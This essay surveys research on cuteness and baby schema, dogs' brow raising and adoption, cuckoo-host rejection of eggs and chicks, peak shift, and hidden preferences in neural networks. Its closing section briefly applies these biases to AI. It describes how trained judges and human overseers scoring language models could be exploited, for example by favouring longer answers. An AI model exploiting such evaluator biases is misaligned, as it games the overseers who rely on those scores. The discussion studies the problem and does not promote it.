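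Lorenz thought that a young animal is cute to the extent that it has the listed features and that these are effective, not that all young animals are cute. This is close to Tinbergen's rule that sign stimuli for the same response add up. Lorenz compiled the list by eye, without measurements, and suggested that experiments might find the ideal ratio of head to body.

Kawaguchi and Waller point out that researchers now use "baby schema" in two ways. Some mean any infant's face as opposed to an adult's, while others mean a set of proportions that any face can have to varying degrees. The second meaning is the useful one for testing whether people respond to the features themselves, because an experimenter can vary the features while keeping the infant the same.

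### Making the same baby cuter

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*. They measured photographs of 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months to find the average face width and the average proportions of the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. They then edited photographs of 17 infants to make a "high" version of each, with a rounder face, higher forehead, larger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and a "low" version with the opposite changes. They kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces still looked normal.

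Students in Philadelphia saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each and rated them from 1 to 5. One group rated how cute each infant was, and another rated how much each infant made them want to take care of it. The analysis included 62 students from the first group and 44 from the second. Using separate groups was sensible because people who had just called a baby cute might have felt they ought to want to look after it.

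The high versions scored highest on both cuteness and the wish to give care, and the low versions scored lowest. Men and women did not differ significantly in their cuteness ratings, but they did differ in their wish to give care. Women wanted to care for the high versions more than for the original faces, while men showed no significant difference between the two.

The standardised effect sizes below come from the published test statistics. Each is the average change in a person's rating divided by the standard deviation of those changes. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

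| Change in wish to care | Women (25) | Men (19) |
|---|---|---|
| From low version to original | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| From original to high version | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| From low version to high version | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Most of these effect sizes are large, but they mainly reflect how consistently people shifted their ratings, and a consistent shift can still be small in points on the scale. The design also made the differences easy to notice, because the students knew that each infant would appear in several versions, while a parent or a stranger sees only one.

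Removing infant features also had a more consistent effect than adding them. For women, the high versions count as mildly supernormal, since they drew a stronger response than the real faces did. But every altered proportion stayed within the range of ordinary infants, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a face more babyish than any baby's.

It is also uncertain whether these are the right features. Glocker and colleagues chose them in advance and left out chubby cheeks and the curve of the forehead, which they could not measure from photographs. Several studies that Kawaguchi and Waller review found that eye size alone is a poor guide to cuteness. Other researchers started from people's ratings and looked for what the cutest infants had in common. They found a wide forehead, a small chin and round cheeks, but also a big smile, which is an expression rather than a facial proportion.

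### Brain scans

In a second experiment, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues showed the same pictures to 16 women without children while scanning their brains (*Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, 2009). Activity in four brain areas rose with the amount of baby schema. One was the nucleus accumbens, which other research has linked to the anticipation of reward. It responded more to the high versions than to the originals, but its responses to the originals and the low versions did not differ significantly. In the ratings, by contrast, the difference between the low versions and the originals was the more reliable one.

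Glocker and colleagues concluded that infant features motivate care by engaging the brain's reward system. The scans fit that explanation, but the nucleus accumbens responds to many things that people like, and the women were rating the faces for cuteness during the scans. Activity there may reflect enjoyment of a pretty picture as much as an urge to look after someone.

The finding has also been hard to replicate. Kawaguchi and Waller cite two studies by another group that found no difference in brain activity between high and low versions. Those studies tested mothers, so parenting experience might explain the discrepancy, but nobody has shown that it does. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (Bos, Spencer and Montoya, 2018) reports brain scans of 23 childless women. Infant faces activated several reward areas, and this activity was related to how much the women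 said they wanted to give care. That result is about infant faces in general, so it doesn't show whether exaggerating the features has any additional effect.

### Do cuter babies get better care?

People can want to take care of a face in a photograph without having to do anything. The evidence on actual care comes mostly from observational studies of families and hospitals. Kawaguchi and Waller describe one study in which mothers of more attractive infants were more affectionate and playful, while mothers of less attractive infants tended towards routine care. In another, premature babies whom nurses rated as more attractive thrived better. A third found that physically abused children had facial proportions that looked older than those of other children their age.

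These findings fit what Lorenz would have expected, but each has other possible explanations. A sick baby may look less attractive and also gain weight more slowly, whatever the nurses do. A baby who smiles a lot may seem both prettier and more fun to play with. People tend to see cuter infants as healthier, and they respond less favourably to faces that show signs of low body weight, premature birth or a disorder. Cuteness may therefore carry some information about health, in which case a parent with limited food or time who favoured a cuter child would be responding at least partly to the child's health.

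It is also unclear how much of the response is inborn. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, found that children aged three to six already looked longer at human, dog and cat faces when the features were made more infant-like, but children that age have seen plenty of cartoons and soft toys. Research cited by Kawaguchi and Waller found that babies of three and a half and six months looked longer at adults than at other infants. This doesn't support the idea that the response is present from birth, but it doesn't rule out an inborn response that develops later.

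### Why might a puppy seem cuter than a baby?

Some people find puppies and kittens cuter than human babies. Lorenz's version of the theory can explain this, even though a response that evolved to protect human infants should be expected to favour them. If people respond to a few features, any animal that happens to have those features will benefit. Evolution would not have removed this bias unless it took too much care away from people's own children.

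There is fairly good evidence that people judge the cuteness of babies and animals in a similar way. Anthony Little (2012) found that making a face more infant-like made it cuter by about the same amount whether it belonged to a baby, an adult human or an adult cat. Golle and colleagues (2013), in *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies*, used an after-effect, like the one that makes a room seem dim after bright sunlight. After looking at very cute babies, people found the next baby less cute than they otherwise would have. Looking at very cute puppies also made babies seem less cute, which suggests that people use some of the same mental processes to judge both. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, found that people reacted more positively to car fronts with babyish proportions, such as larger headlights. Designers apply the same idea to robots.

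In the photographs Borgi and colleagues measured, human infants had wider eyes relative to their faces than kittens or puppies did, so on this measure a puppy is not an exaggerated baby. Eye width averaged 0.19 of face width for infants, 0.15 for kittens and 0.12 for puppies. Kittens' eyes were slightly narrower relative to their faces than adult cats' eyes, and puppies did not differ from adult dogs. If puppies seem cuter than babies, something other than relative eye width must explain it. It could be the soft surface, round body and clumsy movement on Lorenz's original list, which most experiments on faces ignore, or something outside baby schema.

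Finding something cute is also different from wanting to look after it. In the first Glocker experiment, both men and women rated the high-baby-schema faces as cuter than the originals, but only women wanted to care for them more than for the originals. Someone can find a kitten cute and still feel a much stronger duty to a crying child.

The theory has a larger gap for other animals. Kawaguchi and Waller found no study of whether facial features affect how non-human parents treat their young. Chimpanzees seem to recognise an infant's age more by the colour of its face than by the shape. Strong sensitivity to baby schema could be unique to humans, whose infants need an unusual amount of care from many people.

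### Adults with baby faces

People tend to credit baby-faced adults, who have large eyes, round faces and small chins, with childlike qualities such as warmth, honesty and naivety. In mock trials that the psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz ran with Diane Berry in the 1980s, people were less likely to convict baby-faced defendants of deliberate offences but more likely to convict them of negligence. Zebrowitz and Susan McDonald later reported a similar pattern in real small-claims courts.

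The mock trials are better evidence of cause because the researchers could change the face while keeping the case the same. In a real court, baby-faced people may also behave differently or get into different kinds of disputes. A baby face made accusations of negligence more believable and accusations of deliberate harm less so, as if people had reasoned that a childlike person might forget to do something but would hardly plan to do harm. A study that compared only how baby-faced defendants do overall could have missed both effects, since they could cancel out.

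A baby face can also affect what people do. Glocker and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Caroline Keating and others in which adults whose faces had enlarged eyes and lips received more help than adults with more mature faces. Enlarged lips are not on Lorenz's list, and Glocker's high-baby-schema faces had smaller mouths, so the two experiments manipulated somewhat different features. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers* (2026) treats infant-sounding names as baby schema too. As the term covers more kinds of cue, a result for one kind tells us less about the others.

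### Puppy-dog eyes and adoption

Adult dogs resemble wolf puppies in several ways, including their shorter snouts and wider skulls. Biologists use the term neoteny for juvenile features that persist in adults. A common explanation is that neoteny in dogs was a side effect of breeding them to be less aggressive. Another is that people preferred dogs that looked like puppies.

*Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* (Waller, Peirce and colleagues, 2013) tested the second idea in four British animal shelters. The study focused on a movement that raises the inner end of the eyebrow and makes the eye look larger. An experimenter stood in front of each kennel and filmed the dog for two minutes. The team later counted the dog's facial movements and recorded how many days it took to find a home. They used only bull breeds, to limit breed differences, and analysed 27 dogs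 after excluding two with unusually long stays.

Dogs found homes sooner if they raised their brows more often. The researchers' fitted curve predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raised its brows five times in the two minutes, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. The predicted stay falls by about 30 per cent each time the number of brow raises doubles. Tail wagging, which people usually take as a sign of friendliness, was associated with longer stays.

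Adoption is a real and expensive decision, unlike rating a photograph. But the study was small and correlational, and the researchers tested 11 behaviours, which made it more likely that one would appear to matter by chance. Waller and colleagues acknowledge that none of their correlations would remain significant after a standard correction for this, and they call the findings exploratory. They also chose the shape of the curve after looking at the data, so its predictions are best treated as a description of these 27 dogs.

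Even if the link is real, adopters may not have been responding to a puppyish face. People raise their inner brows when they are sad, so the dogs may have looked sad. The movement also exposes more of the white of the eye, which people may find appealing for other reasons.

A larger study of cats gives little support to the idea that cuteness speeds up adoption. In *The Effect of Baby Schema in Cats on Length of Stay*, Jack and Carroll (2022) asked people online to rate the faces of adult cats from an Irish shelter. Cuteness ratings were related to how long the cats had stayed in a first survey of 77 cats, but not in a second survey that added 88 more. Jack and Carroll concluded that cuteness may matter less than they had expected. Their cats all had neutral expressions, so the result provides little evidence about brow raising, but it is evidence against a strong general preference for cute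 faces among people choosing a pet.

### Did people breed the eyebrow?

The claim that dogs evolved this expression to appeal to people rests mainly on anatomy. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves. The muscle that raises the inner brow was well developed in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood nearby. The dogs raised their brows a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. Kaminski and colleagues proposed that people had favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows, perhaps without realising it.

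They describe the muscle as uniformly present in dogs, but in their table they report that they could not find it in one of the six, a Siberian husky. In the text, they say instead that the husky lacked a different muscle, which pulls the outer corner of the eye. With so few animals, one exception matters, particularly because huskies are more closely related to wolves than many other breeds.

A more serious problem is that wild relatives of the dog have the muscle too. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, dissected ten coyotes and found it well developed. The coyotes they tested genetically had no significant dog ancestry, so interbreeding doesn't explain the result. Scientific American reports that anatomists at Midwestern University in Arizona had already found the muscle in an African wild dog from Phoenix Zoo. African wild dogs and coyotes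 branched off before dogs and grey wolves separated, so the simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all four had the muscle and grey wolves lost it.

People could still have influenced what happened next by preferring dogs that used the muscle more. In Kaminski and colleagues' recordings, dogs raised their brows more than wolves did, but the person filming could see which species she was facing. Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour* that people may have unconscious biases towards dogs or wolves, and that the animals can react to subtle differences in a person's face or voice. So some of the difference in brow raising may be a reaction to how people treat the two species.

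It also isn't clear that dogs raise their brows to communicate. In *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* (2017), Kaminski and colleagues found that dogs raised their brows more often when a person faced them than when the person's back was turned, and showing them food made no difference. In *'Puppy Dog Eyes' Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication* (2021), Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues trained 21 dogs to wait at a window for food or a toy, which came either from a person sitting behind the window or from a machine. The dogs raised their brows more often when nobody was there. Only 6 per cent of the brow movements happened without an eye movement, which suggests that dogs mostly raise their brows because they are looking around.

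Every dog did the machine version first, so novelty might explain some of the difference. But if dogs raise their brows mainly when they look at something, the shelter dogs that raised them most may have been the ones that paid most attention to visitors. People may like a dog that looks at them, which would be a more ordinary explanation for the shelter result.

That would also affect whether adopters lose anything by responding to the expression. Waller and colleagues suspect that it reveals little about how good a pet a dog will make, in which case it could draw people away from more suitable animals. But an attentive dog may well be a better companion. The study ended when the dogs left the shelter, so it has no data on which adopters were happier with their choice.

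## Why do most hosts keep feeding the wrong chick, and how do some refuse?

Reed warblers are good at spotting foreign eggs. In the mid-1980s at Wicken Fen, a wetland near Cambridge, they rejected model eggs unlike their own at three-quarters of nests. Yet Davies reports that the common cuckoo's hosts never reject its chick, although it looks nothing like their own young.

Hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, or accepting the chick may be the best they can do given how they recognise their young. Time clearly matters for some species. North American birds with a long history of parasitism by brown-headed cowbirds reject foreign eggs more often than those the cowbird has only recently reached. But reed warblers have had long enough to evolve egg rejection, so a lack of time doesn't easily explain why they accept the chick.

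### Lotem's model

Experiments with model eggs show that hosts learn what their own eggs look like and then reject eggs that differ. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, worked out what would happen if hosts learned to recognise chicks the same way, from the first brood they raise.

A young bird whose first clutch includes a cuckoo egg learns to treat both kinds of egg as its own. This mistake does limited harm. The bird will accept similar cuckoo eggs in future, but it will also accept its own, so it does no worse than a bird that accepts every egg.

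If a cuckoo hatches in a young host's first nest, it pushes everything else out, so the host sees only the cuckoo and learns that its offspring look like that. From then on, the host accepts cuckoos and rejects its own chicks. Lotem called this misimprinting and argued that it harms hosts more than correct learning helps them.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 young warblers each breed for two summers, and a cuckoo takes over one nest in ten. A normal nest produces four young. A bird that abandons a cuckoo chick has time to nest again, but raises only two. Compared with birds that accept any chick, birds that learn from their first brood do as follows:

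- Ninety birds start with their own brood and learn correctly. The next summer, nine of them get a cuckoo, abandon it and raise two young each, a gain of 18.
- Ten birds start with a cuckoo and learn wrongly. The next summer, nine of them have a brood of their own and abandon it, a loss of 36.

More cuckoos wouldn't change the balance. If they took over three nests in ten, 21 birds would correctly abandon a cuckoo and 21 would wrongly abandon their own brood. Learning would help only if a bird gained more by abandoning a cuckoo than it lost by abandoning its own brood. A longer life doesn't help either, because the same comparison applies every summer. Most reed warblers breed for only one or two summers, according to the University of Cambridge.

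The model also predicts that hosts are more likely to recognise chicks when the parasite grows up beside their own young, because the hosts would then learn both kinds. Lotem thought the known cases fitted this prediction. But *When will rejection of parasite nestlings … be favored?*, a later model of hosts that raise both together, starts from the observation that these hosts generally don't reject parasitic chicks either.

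### Do hosts have to learn?

Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, argues that later evidence undermines Lotem's model. The calculation applies only if a bird breeding for the first time doesn't know what its chicks should look like. If the bird is born with a template to compare chicks against, a cuckoo in its first nest can't corrupt that template. Grim points out that first-year birds in many host species already reject foreign eggs, and that most studies have found no effect of a female's age on rejection.

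Some studies do find that experience matters. In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) gave great reed warblers in Hungary one foreign egg before the birds had laid and another once they had five eggs. Seven of eight first-time breeders accepted both. The 11 older birds rejected more, and four of them accepted the first egg but rejected the second. The sample is small, and the older birds may simply have seen more cuckoos.

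Similar evidence about chicks comes from the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird. In *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*, Langmore, Feeney and colleagues (2012) report that females breeding for the first time make more mistakes about chicks than females that have already raised a brood. The first-time breeders may know less about their own chicks or less about cuckoos. Langmore and colleagues also showed fairy-wrens a freeze-dried adult cuckoo at four sites within 3.5 kilometres of one another. Birds mobbed it at the two sites where cuckoos were common but reacted little at the two where cuckoos were rare. Fairy-wrens therefore seem to learn what an adult cuckoo looks like, which they can do without risk of misimprinting on a chick.

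Much of Grim's evidence concerns eggs, which Lotem agreed hosts could safely learn to recognize. The evidence shows that misimprinting can't be a general explanation, but it may still stop reed warblers from rejecting cuckoo chicks.

A host could also refuse a chick without recognising it. Grim suggests that hosts might respond to the number of chicks in the nest, the amount of food they demand or the time they take to leave. A bird that stopped feeding any brood after a fixed number of days would abandon some cuckoos without knowing what its own chicks looked like. Grim knew of only one experiment that had tested the effect of long or costly care.

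### Hosts that refuse

The best evidence of refusal comes from Australia and nearby islands, where bronze-cuckoos parasitise several small birds. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that superb fairy-wrens never abandoned their own broods but abandoned 40 per cent of nests containing a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest containing a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which parasitises them only occasionally.

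A fairy-wren that abandons a cuckoo chick has already lost its brood, so it saves only the time and effort of raising the cuckoo. Gerygones, another group of small songbirds, can save their brood. In 2010, two Japanese-led teams published videos of large-billed and mangrove gerygones removing live cuckoo chicks from the nest with their beaks. Grim notes that the samples were small and that the large-billed gerygones sometimes made mistakes. The mangrove gerygones made none, and acted almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, before it could push out their own young.

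The most complete record comes from New Caledonia, where the fan-tailed gerygone is the shining bronze-cuckoo's only host. In *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (2018), Attisano, Sato and colleagues found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 nests. Fifteen cuckoo chicks hatched, four of them in an incubator before the researchers placed them in nests. The gerygones removed all 15 within 24 hours and never removed a chick of their own.

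Attisano and colleagues estimate that fewer than 3 per cent of cuckoos succeed at their sites, because none succeeded in 30 parasitised nests. But the researchers could follow a cuckoo chick in only half of those nests. Hosts refused all 15 of these chicks, which is statistically compatible with up to about 18 per cent of hatched chicks escaping refusal. The team also saw four young cuckoos that had survived at other sites. Three had already left the nest, and gerygones were feeding them.

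These gerygones must be comparing the cuckoo chick with some kind of template, rather than picking out the odd chick in a brood. Their own chicks come in a bright and a dark form, sometimes in the same nest, and the two forms differ more in skin colour than the cuckoo differs from either. A parasitised nest also typically contains just one gerygone egg and one cuckoo egg, so there is no majority to compare with. Some gerygones removed the cuckoo before their own chicks hatched. Attisano and colleagues don't know whether the template is inborn or learned.

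Down feathers may be part of the template hosts use to recognise their chicks. *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks* (Noh, Gloag and Langmore, 2018) found that large-billed gerygones recognise chicks partly by how many down feathers they have. Seeing an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying also affected whether they rejected a chick. Attisano's research summary, *Application* (2026), describes an experiment in New Caledonia in which researchers removed the down from some chicks, then moved chicks between nests. Gerygones rejected the bare chicks more often. They rejected artificial chicks less often than real ones, and the colour of the artificial chicks made no difference.

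Noh and colleagues conclude that the template must be largely inborn, because learning it from a first brood would be too risky. Their conclusion relies on Lotem's argument, so it isn't independent evidence against the model. If Noh and colleagues are right, gerygones avoid misimprinting because they don't learn from their first brood.

### The fairy-wren's password

Superb fairy-wrens may avoid the problem in another way, by teaching their chicks a call before they hatch. *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens Reveals Intruder Cuckoo Nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) reports that females call to their eggs, and that the chicks' begging calls later contain key elements of the mother's call. Because those elements come from her own call, a female doesn't have to learn from her first brood what her chicks sound like.

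The researchers swapped eggs between nests to find out whether chicks learn the call or inherit it. The chicks' calls resembled their foster mother's call more than their genetic mother's, which is good evidence that chicks learn the call in the egg. The begging calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks were the least similar. Adults responded more to recordings of chicks hatched in their own nest than to recordings of other fairy-wren chicks or cuckoos.

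A cuckoo may have too little time to learn the mother's call. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link*, the mother starts calling on about the tenth day of incubation. Her own embryos then have five days to learn the call, but a cuckoo, which hatches sooner, has only two. A cuckoo could inherit a call like a typical fairy-wren's, but not that of a particular female.

The evidence that chicks learn the call is stronger than the evidence that it protects the nest. The playbacks measured how adults responded to a sound, not whether they abandoned a chick. The researchers suggest that two days is too little time for a cuckoo to learn the call. National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* notes that the study site had very few cuckoos, and that in the earlier research fairy-wrens abandoned only 40 per cent of nests with cuckoos. If the call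 works as a defence, it often fails against the cuckoo that most often uses fairy-wrens as hosts.

Gerygones need a cue other than begging calls, because chicks may not give properly structured calls until they are three or four days old, and by then a gerygone has usually removed the cuckoo. Attisano and colleagues suggest that smell may help, particularly in a dark, enclosed nest, but they haven't tested this.

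### When does refusing pay?

Any defence that sometimes hits the host's own young is worth using only if parasites are common enough. A host should refuse when:

**chance of a parasite × loss avoided by refusing > chance of its own young × average loss from mistaken refusals**

The same rule applies to an overseer deciding whether to reject an AI system's answer.

Davies and his colleagues calculated the breeding success of reed warblers facing cuckoo eggs that closely resemble their own. A normal clutch has four eggs, and the cuckoo replaces one of them. A bird that accepts every egg raises four young if its nest has no cuckoo egg and none if it does.

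A bird that tries to reject the cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time and loses everything. The other 70 per cent of the time it removes the cuckoo egg but breaks an average of half an egg of its own, leaving 2.5. It therefore raises an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 young. If there is no cuckoo egg, it still makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does, which reduces its average from 4 young to about 3.6.

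Refusing therefore gains a host 1.75 young in a parasitised nest and loses it 0.4 in a normal one. The gain and loss balance when cuckoos parasitise about 19 per cent of nests, or 17 per cent with the unrounded figure of 3.64 instead of 3.6. The table compares the policies at three parasitism rates that Davies gives for reed warblers.

| Share of nests parasitised | Average young if the host accepts | Average young if it tries to reject |
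|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain as a whole) | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| 9% (fenland sites, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.43 |
| 22% (fenland sites, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.19 |

When parasites are rare, even a host that rarely makes mistakes can do better by accepting every egg. In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, Lindholm (1999) used a similar model but assumed a lower chance of removing the cuckoo egg and a smaller loss from each mistake. If cuckoos parasitised 1 per cent of nests, a host that mistakenly threw out one of its own eggs in more than about one in 190 unparasitised nests would do better never to reject an egg.

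Reed warblers seem to reject more eggs when the risk of parasitism is higher. As parasitism at Wicken Fen fell from 22 per cent of nests in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97, rejection of eggs unlike their own fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies thinks this was too fast to be genetic change. Showing the birds a stuffed cuckoo at the nest also made them reject more eggs. But Lindholm found no such effect at two sites with little or no parasitism, even after playing cuckoo calls at one of them for hours a day.

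Birds at those two sites often seemed to know that an egg was foreign and kept it anyway. Lindholm saw some of them peck a solid model egg up to 100 times in half an hour. Those that pecked were no more likely to reject the egg than to accept it, whereas at Wicken Fen pecking led to rejection. A host that accepts a parasite may therefore have noticed it.

### Why chicks are refused less often than eggs

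*The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (Grim, 2006) argues that few hosts reject parasitic chicks because they rarely encounter them. A host that removes most cuckoo eggs seldom meets a cuckoo chick, so it has little to gain from recognising one.

Suppose there are 1,000 nests, 100 of them with a cuckoo egg, and that abandoning a cuckoo chick lets the host raise two more young. If hosts accept every egg, rejecting all 100 chicks would gain them 200 young. The other 900 nests contain 3,600 young, so hosts raise more young overall by rejecting chicks if they mistakenly abandon fewer than one in 18 of their own broods. If hosts remove three-quarters of the cuckoo eggs, only 25 cuckoo chicks remain, and rejecting them gains 50 young. Rejection then increases the number of young only if hosts mistakenly abandon fewer than about one in 78 of their own broods.

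Grim's explanation predicts that hosts should reject chicks mainly when they can't keep out the eggs. Superb fairy-wrens and gerygones fit this prediction, since neither rejects cuckoo eggs. In New Caledonia, Attisano found that gerygones removed undersized artificial eggs of any colour but never full-sized ones. He concludes that they recognise cuckoo eggs but can't grasp them. They plausibly can't grasp them, but they may be removing the small eggs because of size alone, which wouldn't show that they recognise cuckoo eggs.

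The dunnock doesn't fit so well. It accepts cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own and suffers about as much parasitism as hosts that reject them, yet it doesn't reject the chick either. Dunnocks may not have had time to evolve a defence.

Parasites can also punish hosts for refusing. Davies cites experimental evidence that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject their eggs. A magpie may then do better to accept the egg, because it can raise some of its own young alongside the cuckoo.

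### Refusal produces better mimics

When hosts reject parasites that look wrong, the parasites that survive are those that resemble the host's own eggs or chicks. Common cuckoos whose hosts are good at spotting foreign eggs lay eggs that match fairly well, but those that use dunnocks lay pale brown, spotted eggs among the dunnock's plain blue ones.

Bronze-cuckoo chicks show the same pattern. *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* (Langmore, Stevens and colleagues, 2011) describes chicks that look like the host's young, unlike most other cuckoo chicks. The shining bronze-cuckoo has separate subspecies in Australia, New Caledonia and New Zealand, and Attisano reports that the chicks of each look and sound like those of the local host. The calls of each subspecies are more like its host's than like those of the other subspecies, which suggests that they evolved to match the host.

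Cuckoo chicks match the hosts' own chicks most closely where hosts don't reject them. Refusal could still have driven this mimicry if these hosts once rejected cuckoo chicks but can no longer tell the difference. Or they may never have refused, and Grim warns that chicks can look alike for reasons unrelated to parasitism. To test this, researchers would have to make the cuckoo chicks look or sound different and see whether the hosts then rejected them.

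In New Caledonia, cuckoo chicks have evolved to resemble gerygone chicks in several ways, but gerygones still removed them, so the hosts must be using some remaining difference. The cuckoo chicks have white down, which the Australian subspecies lacks, and their skin colour is between those of the two gerygone forms. The colour analysis included only three cuckoo chicks, but the down is easy to see.

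Mimicry also protects a parasite by making refusal riskier for the host. A reed warbler that never confused a cuckoo egg with its own would save 2.5 young by removing it and lose nothing in a normal nest, so it should reject at any level of parasitism. With a 30 per cent error rate, accepting is the better choice when fewer than about 19 per cent of nests are parasitised. Davies found that reed warblers accepted 97 per cent of model eggs that resembled their own.

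## Why can trained judges be exploited, and what carries over from animals to AI?

A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo egg closely resembling its own has failed to tell the two apart. A gull chick that pecks harder at a banded rod than at a model of its parent's head has made a different kind of mistake, because the rod looks nothing like the head. Sharper eyesight might help the warbler, but it wouldn't obviously help the chick.

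Mistakes like the chick's can be a side effect of becoming good at telling things apart. A receiver has to apply what it has learned or inherited to things it has never encountered, and its past successes don't guarantee that it will judge them correctly. This is true of both birds and the artificial neural networks that score language models' answers.

### Peak shift

A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of one colour will also peck at similar colours, though less often the more they differ from the original. Psychologists call this generalisation. If the training also includes an unrewarded colour, the bird often responds most to a colour that is further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one is. This is called peak shift.

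*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes a common explanation for peak shift. Each colour activates many overlapping elements in the animal's perception. Reward strengthens the elements activated by the rewarded colour, and the lack of reward weakens those activated by the unrewarded one. Elements that respond to both colours end up weak, so the animal responds most strongly to a colour that shares fewer elements with the unrewarded colour than the rewarded colour does.

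Suppose an animal is rewarded for responding to shade 5 of green but not to shade 4. In the invented figures below, its response to each shade is the effect of the rewarded training minus the effect of the unrewarded training.

| Shade | Pull towards responding, from shade 5 | Pull against responding, from shade 4 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 29 |
| 6 | 88 | 49 | 39 |
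| 7 | 61 | 26 | 35 |
| 8 | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| 9 | 14 | 4 | 10 |

The animal responds most to shade 6, which it has never seen. Its response is weaker at shade 9, because that shade has little in common with either training colour.

This account predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. In the example, it predicts a smaller shift if the unrewarded shade is further from the rewarded one. But *Generalization of color by chickens* reports a smaller shift in chicks trained on two similar colours than in chicks trained on two very different ones.

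Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. They found similar patterns whether the response was learned or inherited, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimuli. The pattern did depend on the kind of feature that changed. Responses peak close to what is familiar when a change rearranges the stimulation reaching the senses without adding to it, but they often keep rising when the stimulation becomes more intense, as with a louder noise. A new, more intense stimulus can therefore draw a much stronger response than any stimulus the animal has met before.

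People often behave differently from animals because they find a rule. Someone who knows that one category is darker than the other will be most accurate with the very darkest and lightest examples, however unfamiliar they look. Lee and Livesey trained people to sort patterns of nine coloured circles that differed slightly in both size and colour, and told them to attend to one of the two. In the test, one group could apply their rule on every trial, and their accuracy kept rising as the patterns became more extreme. The other group could apply it easily on only half the trials, and they showed a peak shift. People seem to learn what the examples look like as well as the rule, and to judge by appearance when the rule is unreliable.

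This result applies only loosely to people who rate AI systems, because sorting a pattern correctly is different from liking it. Still, it suggests that having a rule may not protect them. An overseer who has concluded that longer answers are more thorough could keep preferring longer ones well past the point where a pigeon's response would have weakened.

### Hidden preferences in neural networks

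In the early 1990s the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used artificial neural networks to study why such biases arise. These networks consist of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the desired responses. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes one of their models, in which the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length and the output represented the strength of a female's response. Enquist and Arak trained the network with a procedure that mimics natural selection.

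Enquist and Arak (1993) concluded in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* that mechanisms for recognising signals inevitably have biases, and that these biases may be enough to explain the evolution of exaggerated male ornaments. In a companion paper the same year, Arak and Enquist called the biases "hidden preferences". These preferences have no effect until a sender happens to produce a signal that triggers them.

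Two networks trained on the same target can end up with different hidden preferences. A network that has to accept a tail of 6 centimetres and reject one of 4 could have a response that peaks at 6, or one that keeps rising with length. Both versions score perfectly in training and differ only when shown a male with a 9-centimetre tail.

The biologists Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks with so few units and connections could not establish general principles of perception. They also argued that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals resembled peak shift or supernormal responses less than Enquist and Arak supposed. They did accept that more sophisticated networks can reproduce known properties of real visual systems.

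They also suspected that another result, a preference for symmetry, came from the way the model was set up. In 1994 Enquist and Arak had reported that when networks and patterns evolved together, the patterns became symmetrical and brightly coloured, and had suggested that animals' ornaments are symmetrical because receivers have to recognise them from any angle.

Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, rebuilt this model and got the same result. The network had to pick out a square of 25 coloured pixels, shown in nine positions and four orientations, from white, black and random squares. But the four orientations were a quarter-turn apart, and a real object can appear at any angle. A fish would have to spend time swimming vertically and upside down to give its mate a comparable set of views. When they used 16 orientations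 instead, the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour, even if they started out perfectly symmetrical. The preference was for uniformity, and the complex symmetry had come from showing the patterns only at right angles.

Even the bright colours may have been an artefact. In a longer version of the paper, *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models* (1996), Bullock and Cliff point out that the program reset any mutation that pushed a colour beyond its maximum or minimum. Colours near these limits therefore changed less often and could have accumulated there without any preference for them.

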